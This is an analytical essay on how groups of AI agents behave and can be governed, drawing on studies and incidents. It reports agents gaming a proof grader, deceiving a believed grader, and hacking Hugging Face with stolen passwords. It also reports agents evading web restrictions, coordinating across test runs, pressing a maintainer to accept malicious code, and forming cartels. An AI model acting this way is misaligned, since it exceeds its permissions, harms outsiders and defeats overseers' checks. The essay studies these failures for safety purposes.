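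The truces are the strongest evidence that newer models can handle a conflict better, but in some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before later restoring their access. A more capable agent can use force faster, so it may do more damage before it makes peace.

A truce between agents also may not give their owners what they want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. If three departments of a company had each sent one of these agents, two departments would have had their instructions abandoned without knowing about the contest.

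### What only one agent knows

Agents with a common goal face a different difficulty, because only one of them may know the decisive fact. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job applicants, Ann and Bea. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour, and each knows a different one of the four points in Bea's favour. Every agent therefore starts with three points for Ann and one for Bea, although the full record favours Bea.

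Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems like this, including investments and property purchases, with 400 episodes per model. The agents in each group discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups had enough information but failed to use it.

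Most groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because Anthropic had arranged the shared facts to mislead them, so the figures do not show how often a group would err on ordinary decisions. They do suggest that a group can overlook a warning that any of its members would heed if it had all the facts. In a hospital, for example, the warning might be a patient's allergy that only one agent knows about.

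Telling agents to trust one another more would not be a safe remedy. In a companion test, an agent chose routes and made other decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could notice when reports contradicted each other. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy on the routing task stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. More scepticism would help here, but it would make it harder for the only agent that knows Bea's decisive merit to persuade the others. Anthropic points out that human institutions don't apply the same level of trust in every case. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness.

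### Organisations that drop their members' scruples

A group can also overlook a moral limit. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one model working alone with an organisation of several copies of it, which had different roles, communicated with one another and shared a goal.

Ten of their twelve tasks asked for business advice in situations drawn from US enforcement cases. In one, based on a discriminatory lending case, a regional bank wanted higher profits. The other two tasks asked for software. One was for a news service that wanted more views from a collection in which false stories attracted more readers. The other was for a hospital that wanted to save money on possible cases of sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

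The researchers scored the business advice on its commercial value and on how well it followed the published principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. An AI judge did most of the scoring, but people also rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from organisations. These human raters gave the organisations an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more tasks, which raised their ethics scores, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference the AI judge found.

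Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. An agent responsible for the whole proposal considered who might suffer from it, while one that only prepared financial projections did not. When some agents raised ethical objections by email, others ignored the objections and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised false stories. The colleague had designed a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without comment. Having a reviewer may have made the first agent less careful, since each could assume that the other was responsible.

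The researchers also sampled 90 organisations of different shapes and sizes, and found that structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more. The table compares the organisations' average scores with those of single agents running the same model.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
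| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethical gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the news task, the single agent and the organisation both improved, but the gap between them did not change. By the same estimates, Opus 4.5 organisations scored at least as well on ethics in all three settings as a single Opus 4.1 agent. Better individual training thus improved the groups too, even where the gap remained.

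The organisations' commercial advantage shrank along with their ethical disadvantage. Much of that commercial advantage may have come from proposals that a single agent would have declined to make. If so, companies have a reason to prefer the less ethical organisation, and a developer who removes the ethical disadvantage also removes part of the organisation's commercial appeal.

Shen and colleagues show that good behaviour can fail to carry over from single agents to an organisation. They chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results do not show how common this is in general. They also found no consistent gap between single agents and organisations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working together.

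### Claude agents in mixed company

All these groups consisted of copies of one model, but agents in an open market will meet agents from other developers. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied such encounters over a longer period in a simulated town. Ten agents lived there for 15 days. They had more than 120 tools and a town hall where they could vote on new rules, and they had to maintain their energy to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software let agents steal, burn buildings and punch one another.

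Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, published in May 2026, reports results from four towns with one model each and a fifth with a mixture of models.

| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 |

According to the company, Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. This suggests that a safe agent can learn bad habits from others, though the paper's figures make the change much less dramatic. Akkil and colleagues counted 237 crimes in the mixed town, against the company's 352, and attributed 216 of the 237 to two Gemini agents. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, or about 0.04%, and one agent committed all three.

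Mixing different agents together appears to have made some of them behave better. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. An agent's neighbours can presumably improve its behaviour as well as worsen it, as supporters of mutual correction would hope.

The Claude agents did not fully keep the rules among themselves either. The crime count covered only theft, violence and arson, so it left out deception. When the team checked agents' statements against the town's accounts, they confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town of agents asking for money and falsely claiming to have none left, the most confirmed deceptions in any town. By this measure, Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town, where the team confirmed 12 deceptions, none of them by Claude agents.

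The evidence is also thin. The team ran each version of the town several times but published figures from only one run of each, so three crimes by one agent in one run could be chance. They say the overall pattern held across runs although the numbers varied, and they make no causal claims about the models.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to Verdict, it builds agents for companies, along with the systems that coordinate them, and its chief executive used the study to argue that such systems need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that software cannot do certain things. The argument still has merit, because if the software had refused every attempt at theft, no agent could have stolen, whatever its neighbours did. Miller and Drexler proposed much the same for their computer markets in 1988. But blocking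 theft would not have stopped agents from falsely claiming to be poor, because they did so in ordinary messages.

One bad agent can do harm even if it corrupts no others. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes experiments in which agents tried to arrange a meeting for their owners. When the experimenters replaced one honest agent with one that answered promptly but kept inventing reasons why its owner could not attend, the others often postponed the meeting beyond the week they had been given. Their instructions did not specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting, so the honest agents failed even though they behaved reasonably. A clearer rule might have solved this without any change to the agents.

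### Whether misconduct spreads

The larger worry is that misconduct will spread from one agent to many. Anderson thinks this may have happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because some of them cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. He acknowledges that the agents most likely to find the group's message board were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it caused agents to misbehave.

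He also describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs through public code repositories. During the same testing, Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code. Such incidents show that agents can form groups nobody planned, but they don't show how much being in a group changes the agents.

Anderson distinguishes two ways that many agents can go wrong together. One agent may persuade another, or all of them may meet the same trigger, such as a misleading file in a shared code library. Filtering messages between agents could stop persuasion but would not stop a shared trigger. Anderson recommends running monitors on different models from the agents they watch, and shared triggers are another reason to do so.

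The most encouraging evidence concerns persuasion. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce at present. He adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to invent test ideas of the kind that would spread in a real group. Other researchers have studied how one model influences another through associations that a reader of the messages would not notice, which would be much harder to filter.

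Anderson also expects groups that escape control to have more ambitious goals than lone agents, because an agent that wants something difficult has more reason to recruit help. This is plausible but largely untested. In the Hugging Face incident, the group sought only the answers to its test.

### How far training each agent helps

Training individual agents helps most when a group fails because its members react badly. The agents that sabotaged each other could have stopped and asked a person, as newer models usually did. Agents that alone knew a decisive fact could have argued harder for its importance, and Mythos 5 groups used such facts far more often than other groups did. Both improvements came with new versions of the model, without anyone redesigning the group.

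Training helps less when each agent does what its owner wants at someone else's expense. A developer could teach agents to refuse to discuss prices with competitors, but teaching a selling agent to ignore public prices is harder. An owner who profits from high prices may also choose an agent without such training. Fines or changes to the market would therefore be needed as well.

Making each agent safe cannot be enough when no agent has the information needed to recognise the harm. The hospital agent that publishes the shared folder could be honest and still not know where the notes came from. Someone could label the notes as private so that agent doesn't publish them. But this changes what passes between the agents, and only a person or program that can see both of them could tell that the label is needed.

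Training meant to fix one problem can also create another. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do business, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Teaching agents to cooperate carries the opposite risk, because an agent that readily takes instructions from other agents may join in their misconduct.

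The experiments therefore support training agents better and testing groups separately. They don't support assuming that any group of individually certified agents is safe. They also don't show that groups are always worse than their members, since the gap sometimes nearly disappeared and the Grok agents did better in groups than alone.

It is unclear whether the improvement in newer models will last outside these tests. The truces were between copies of one model, which may understand one another easily. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5 would settle as peacefully with two agents from other companies, or with one built to exploit its willingness to compromise. A useful test would repeat the three-language experiment with mixed models and measure both the number of truces and the damage done before each one.

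Group size is another uncertainty, because most of these groups had between three and sixteen members, and behaviour that is rare in a small group may matter in a large one. At the rate the two Claude agents broke rules in the mixed town, 1,000 agents taking 1,000 actions a day would commit about 370 violations daily. A 15-day run with ten agents cannot show whether those violations would remain isolated or whether other agents would copy them.

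## Whether groups of agents can police themselves

Whether one agent's violation spreads depends partly on how the other agents respond. They are present when trouble starts and can read one another's messages much faster than people can, so they could be useful guards if they were willing and had the power to act.

Human communities have policed themselves for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups of people who share a pasture, a fishing ground or an irrigation system. Many economists expected users to ruin such a resource unless a government or private owner controlled it, because each user gains by taking a little more. Ostrom found communities that had avoided this by making and enforcing their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from grazing more cows on the shared mountain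 pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined villagers who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to check.

Ostrom drew eight principles from the communities that lasted. Four of them are especially relevant to groups of agents:

- *Monitoring.* The users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and how others use it.
- *Graduated sanctions.* A first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
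- *A say in the rules.* Most of the people whom a rule affects can take part in changing it.
- *Conflict resolution.* Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

These principles support one another. Most people will follow a rule as long as they think others are following it, and monitoring lets them check. A small penalty gets a farmer who broke a rule in a bad year to follow it again without making an enemy. Ostrom also studied communities that failed and found few of the principles there, which makes her evidence stronger than if she had studied only successful ones. The principles may work less well for agents, because villagers expect to live beside one another for decades and an agent may exist for only an afternoon.

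### A cheat in a shared library

In September 2026 a team at Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that shared a library of mathematical proofs. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the team gave them 71 problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that any cheating would be caught and get no credit. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read the library, to which the system added every proof that an automatic grader accepted.

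The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the team wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and had not set out to test their honesty. The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found that the grader checked a theorem's text but not whether the meaning of its symbols had been changed. An agent could therefore turn an unsolved conjecture into a trivially true statement and get credit for proving it. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

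At first, agents picked up the cheat without anyone recommending it. They searched the library for good techniques, found the false proofs and worked out how they had passed. Later, some agents also shared the method in messages. The DeepMind team sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
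| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 refused to use it, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that the instruction not to cheat failed entirely. However, the study cannot show whether the agents refused because of the instruction or because of their earlier training.

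The platform's rules gave the converts a reason to start cheating. Each problem was permanently locked to the first agent whose proof passed, so an honest agent could work on a problem for a long time and lose it to another agent that cheated in moments. Some agents also saw false proofs enter the library without any penalty, and one decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Ostrom's account of monitoring would predict this, since people stop following a rule when they see others break it without penalty.

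The whistleblowers tried several remedies. One agent audited the library, warned three other agents privately and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored order. Another tested the flaw, declined to use it, reported it to the organisers and posted a public warning. Others asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several whistleblowers and some of the agents that had cheated proposed repairs to the grader.

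None of this stopped the cheating. Complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run. The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. They also had very little time. According to the public warning that Clark quotes, all the problems had already gone.

Different rules might have let the whistleblowers stop the false proofs. The platform could have held each accepted proof for ten minutes before locking the problem, and let any 15 agents suspend the proof during that time. The 24 whistleblowers could then have suspended the false proofs, while the 14 cheats would have been too few to suspend honest ones. A threshold of three would have worked faster, but it would also have let the nine exploiters block their rivals' honest work. Such a rule is safe only if the honest agents who are paying attention outnumber the dishonest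 ones.

The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But the agents were all copies of one model, and another model might produce a quite different split between agents that cheat and agents that object.

### Twelve hundred agents on a hidden message board

Objectors were rare among the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents’ actions and reasoning.

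OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into this way, so some agents could not complete their task honestly. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation.

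But the agents all downloaded software from the same store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, one of them worked out how to leave short messages there and asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. OpenAI had replaced the store on 6 July after a security investigation. The replacement erased the messages earlier agents had left there, but the new agents rebuilt a message board within about a day of starting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

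The agents also developed rules for working together. They claimed particular jobs, asked others to hold off and gave them a chance to veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. Another agent checked how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages in a way that others could verify. These customs sometimes failed, as when one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

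An agent with a large computing budget soon became a leader without being appointed. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and divided the work among hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments.

Much of this work was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting those strings, because OpenAI was not using a grader that read their records. But the agents believed that such a grader existed and would disqualify anyone who had obtained a string improperly, so they started several large projects to deceive it.

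The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, as agents searched for clues to how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts, and early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part altogether. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were trying to get information about the grader or access to it.

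Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen access but refused to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. One agent asked whether it could email a researcher from a compromised account to request data. Another vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. More often, agents set their doubts aside. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

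Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. One agent that found an exposed secret key called for urgent containment, but addressed its message to the board.

The group did not end the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

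The broad outline of this account is well supported, but some details are less certain. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

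### Why one group objected more than the other

The DeepMind team argues, according to the Indian Express, that depriving agents of legitimate communication channels only encourages them to build hidden ones, and that developers should provide attractive channels and monitor them. An earlier incident, in June 2026, fits the first part of this argument. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed only to read the web, but they found a way to write on a German wiki. According to Clark, they left 18,000 posts there, largely to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

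DeepMind's agents had an obvious place to complain to people, and that difference may matter more than open channels. If someone had been reading the complaints, that channel might have stopped the cheating. Open channels cannot be the whole explanation, because the hidden board was open to every agent that found it, and its members could see the attack being planned as clearly as DeepMind's agents could see the false proofs. In the DeepMind run, an official channel also spread the cheat.

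The two groups also differed in who suffered from the misconduct. In the DeepMind run, honest agents could no longer solve a problem once a cheat had taken it, so they had a reason of their own to object. The agents on the hidden board had separate tasks, and a new way to deceive the grader could help them all. Their misconduct harmed OpenAI, Hugging Face and other outsiders instead. Ostrom's communities were more like the DeepMind run, because users police one another when each of them loses if someone takes too much.

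Selection probably mattered too. All 100 of DeepMind's agents had access to the library from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents mostly found the board while looking for ways to cheat. At the peak, attackers made up more than 90% of the agents active on the board. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total, while 14% of DeepMind's agents cheated. That lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved better, because most of them never found the board and so never had to choose whether to join the attack.

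The models and their safeguards were different too. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and describes as highly persistent. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could have made them treat messages from other agents as instructions. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off that model's cyber classifiers, which detect dangerous hacking requests, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability.

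Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the groups differed in all of them. Researchers could separate some of the causes by repeating the DeepMind run with another model, or by letting several agents get credit for the same problem, so that cheating no longer took work from others. If the change to credit sharply reduced the number of whistleblowers, their objections had probably depended on losing work themselves.

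The cases show that a group can organise well and still behave badly. The agents on the hidden board had owners, vetoes, precedents and signatures, and used them mainly to cheat more effectively. Likewise, fishermen who agree to limit their catch may save the fish, but they may also be keeping prices high. Ostrom's principles help a group achieve its members' aims, so they protect outsiders only if the members care about outsiders or someone gives outsiders a say.

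### Sharing a lake

Controlled experiments, unlike incidents, can vary one condition at a time. An early series used GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Its agents share a lake of fish, a pasture for sheep or an environment that their factories pollute. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes groups of five agents, all running on the same model. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to take. If they take too much, the resource collapses permanently.

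Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and the fish left each month double by the next, up to 100 tons. If each of the five agents takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, only 40 remain, and the stock recovers to 80. After a second month at the same rate, it recovers to only 40. The agents want 60, so they empty the lake in the third month. A small excess can therefore destroy the fishery, although nothing looks badly wrong after the first month.

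Most models available in 2024 could not manage a shared resource for long. One remedy was to tell each agent, before it chose, the most it could take without shrinking the resource if every agent took the same amount. This helped because many agents had failed to work out the long-term effects of their choices.

Such a reminder informs agents but gives them no power over one another. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 30. The lake falls to 30 tons and recovers to only 60, so the four lose future catches, while the fifth has taken three times as much as any of them. The fifth agent may already understand this arithmetic, so explaining it may not change its behaviour. The others need a way to make overfishing unprofitable.

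### A rule with and without penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties achieve more than a written rule. Two AI-run companies sold the same two products over many rounds. Each company chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. Like the sellers that matched prices without talking, such companies can divide a market without exchanging messages. Each gradually leaves one of the products to the other.

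The researchers scored this division from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). Some specialisation is normal when companies have different costs, so they compared each result with what two competing companies would do in the same market. They ran 90 simulations under each of three arrangements, using six combinations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

In the first arrangement, the companies had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions forbade it. In the third, a separate program checked the public record of sales for signs of market division and applied a published scale of penalties, from a warning to a fine to a suspension. A company could return to good standing by waiting or by competing properly, and it received a notice of its status each round.

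Half of the simulations without a rule ended in severe collusion, compared with 5.6% of those with penalties, or about five out of 90. Penalties also lowered the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8, which is still close to the score of 2 that the researchers call moderate collusion. Forbidding collusion in the instructions brought no reliable improvement.

It is less clear which part of the third arrangement worked. The companies received both penalties and regular notices about their conduct, and the notices might have had some effect on their own. A fourth arrangement with notices but no penalties would have separated their effects. The enforcement program also checked for much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure success. The companies could have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high in another way, such as by both producing less of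 everything.

The experiment's scale of penalties resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, and events on the hidden board suggest why graduated penalties may be better than disqualification. Agents there believed that seeing an improperly obtained string would disqualify them permanently. Those who had seen one had little left to lose, so other agents recruited them for experiments that might end their runs. A penalty they could recover from might have given them a reason to return to honest work, at least if their tasks had been possible.

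In both incidents and this experiment, a written rule prohibited the misconduct. Some agents in the DeepMind run broke the rule because they decided nobody was enforcing it. OpenAI's agents thought a grader was enforcing theirs and worked hard to deceive it. Threatening penalties does little if agents don't believe the threat, and may otherwise only teach them to hide their conduct better. Penalties are more likely to work if the evidence comes from records the agents cannot alter, such as those of completed sales.

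### Who holds office

Institutions also differ in who has power and who can check it. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) had agents play government bodies, such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, under three designs labelled "communist", "socialist" and "US federal". The labels refer to simplified designs, not real countries. The designs differ in how far they concentrate executive power and how they organise oversight. The "socialist" design spread authority most widely and relied on collective oversight.

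An AI judge then searched 28,112 passages from the simulations for abuses of power. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the judge found at least one case of severe corruption, such as a serious abuse of authority or an exchange of favours.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60 | 30 | 50 |
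| Qwen3.5-2B | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 | 50 | 100 |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the design of the government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model is corrupt in nearly every run. This holds for GPT-5-mini and Claude. The two models' average rate of severe corruption ranges from 5% to 30% depending on the design, while the average across designs is 26% for GPT-5-mini and 17% for Claude. Across all six models, however, the choice of model matters more, with averages ranging from 17% to 100% by model and from 45% to 63% by design.

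They suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any design. Their results do not fit this well, because the model that was corrupt in every run is small, and Claude, which is much more capable, had the lowest average. A simpler reading is that a good design helps models that already behave fairly well much more than it helps the others.

The best design may also depend on the model. Claude did worst under the "US federal" design, and GPT-5-mini under the "communist" one. Judging by the percentages, each combination was run only about ten times, so a difference of one or two runs could easily be chance. When the researchers removed the political labels, GPT-5-mini failed in broadly the same ways, so it was not just reacting to them. Simple safeguards reduced the risk in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe corruption.

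### Policing that nobody has tried

In the market experiment, people wrote the rules and a separate program enforced them. This is good evidence that agents respond to enforcement, but it does not show that they can enforce rules themselves. DeepMind's whistleblowers were willing to enforce a rule but had no power to do so. A natural next experiment would be to give them that power, perhaps by letting a group of agents suspend a suspicious proof until a person has looked at it.

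A majority of cheats could use such powers to suspend honest work, and sellers that had agreed on a price could use them to punish any that undercut it. Experimenters could measure this danger by adding known cheats to a group a few at a time until the agents' powers began to protect the cheats. Allowing appeals to an outside person or well-tested program that could reverse decisions might help the group withstand more cheats, but it would also slow enforcement. In the DeepMind run, a reviewer who took half an hour would have been too late.

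Agents have also had little chance to make their own rules. Ostrom thought people follow rules better when they help make them, partly because such rules fit local conditions better. DeepMind's agents showed some knowledge of local conditions when they proposed repairs to the grader. It is unclear whether agents would also be more likely to follow rules they had helped write, or would write loopholes into them.

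It is also unclear what counts as a penalty for an agent. Fines, bonds and reputation work only if the agent or its owner takes the expected loss into account. Some of OpenAI's agents knowingly risked their own tasks to help the group, and threatening to lower their individual scores would do little to deter them. Penalising the whole group might work better, but it would also punish the few agents that refused to take part, unless those that reported the misconduct were exempt.

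Group size may also change the answer. The market experiment involved two companies at a time, and GovSim involved five agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, have begun to study populations closer in size to the group on the hidden board. In a group of five, everyone can notice who is taking too many fish, but in DeepMind's group of 100, most agents did not notice the cheating. A larger group would depend even more on the few members that checked for it.

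## Whether many agents will outperform one, and for how long

Even if a group of agents polices itself well, that protection ends when its owners replace the group with a single stronger system. If a bank handles payments with twelve limited agents that check one another, and a rival does the same work at half the cost with one general agent, the first bank will be under pressure to drop its safeguards unless regulators require its rival to have the same ones.

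### Specialists against a general model

Tomašev and colleagues forecast patchwork AGI largely because of cost. They argue that even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less.

How much a specialist agent's lower price matters depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a general agent charges 1.00 per job and gets 95% of jobs right, while a specialist charges 0.10 and gets 90% right. The specialist saves 0.90 per job but makes one extra mistake in every twenty jobs, so it is the better choice if a mistake costs less than 18. That probably covers sorting invoices but not reading medical scans. If the general agent's price fell to 0.20, the specialist would be worth using only where a mistake costs less than 2.

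A business can also try the specialist first and send only its failures to the general agent. At the original prices this costs 0.20 per job on average, provided that it costs little to check which jobs the specialist got wrong. The saving also has to cover the cost of finding and briefing the specialist. Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of agents to remain sparse if connecting them stays expensive, and to grow very quickly if common standards make it almost free.

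They also argue, like Hayek, that useful knowledge is too dispersed for one system to serve every need best. They add that a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, its *context*, while a group can divide a larger body of material among its members. But dispersed knowledge does not require different models. Two hospitals could each give a copy of the same general model access to their own records.

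The argument for one general agent starts from what a group loses when its members hand work to each other. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put it mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a group write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that has read everything could always write the same summary and answer from that, so at its best it does at least as well as the group.

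This proof assumes the single agent perfectly uses what it reads. Real models often overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so a group that filters the material first may do better. The proof also assumes the single agent has access to everything, which competing companies or hospitals with private records may refuse to allow.

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that take several linked facts to answer, and gave single agents and five kinds of group the same allowance of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. With 500 tokens for reasoning, single agents averaged 39% correct and the best kind of group 38%. The groups did better with 100 tokens, but that was too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. Even with 500 tokens, two kinds of group running Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the single agent on one set of questions, by 66% to 60%. However, Tran and Kiela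 found that Gemini's token limits did not reliably control its reasoning, which can make groups look better than they are.

A general model also has an advantage in learning. If its developer improves how it reads contracts, every customer gets the improvement at once, whereas the owners of a thousand separate specialists would each have to make it themselves. Specialists adapted from a general model narrow this gap, because their owners can adapt the new version when it comes out, though those owners then depend on the general model's developer.

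### Which tasks gain from a group

The broadest comparison so far is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that measured overlapping errors. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, working alone and in groups of up to four agents. In some groups the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. Others had a coordinator, direct discussion between agents, or both. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of group changed the success rate compared with a single agent, averaged across models.

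| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies operations. By contrast, crafting a wall in the game Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and then crafting, in that order. The groups assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so they used much of their allowance on messages.

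Working in a group lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all the tasks and kinds of group. That average matters little to a company that can use a group for some jobs and a single agent for others. Groups also cost more. Kim, Gu and colleagues allowed groups and single agents the same total number of steps, but estimate that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance.

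They also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a task. If this holds, groups will be worth their cost on fewer and fewer existing tasks as models improve. People may then give groups harder tasks that single agents still fail. The 45% figure is imprecise, though, because it depends on an estimated effect of group size that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their results also include exceptions above and below the threshold. The best groups improved on single agents at office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, but hardly helped with command-line work, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time.

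One result suggests that groups of agents do about as well without a coordinator, at least on tasks that suit groups. In financial analysis, groups whose agents talked directly to one another did nearly as well as groups with a coordinator (+75% against +81%), and they did better at web research and office tasks. However, the groups were very small, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

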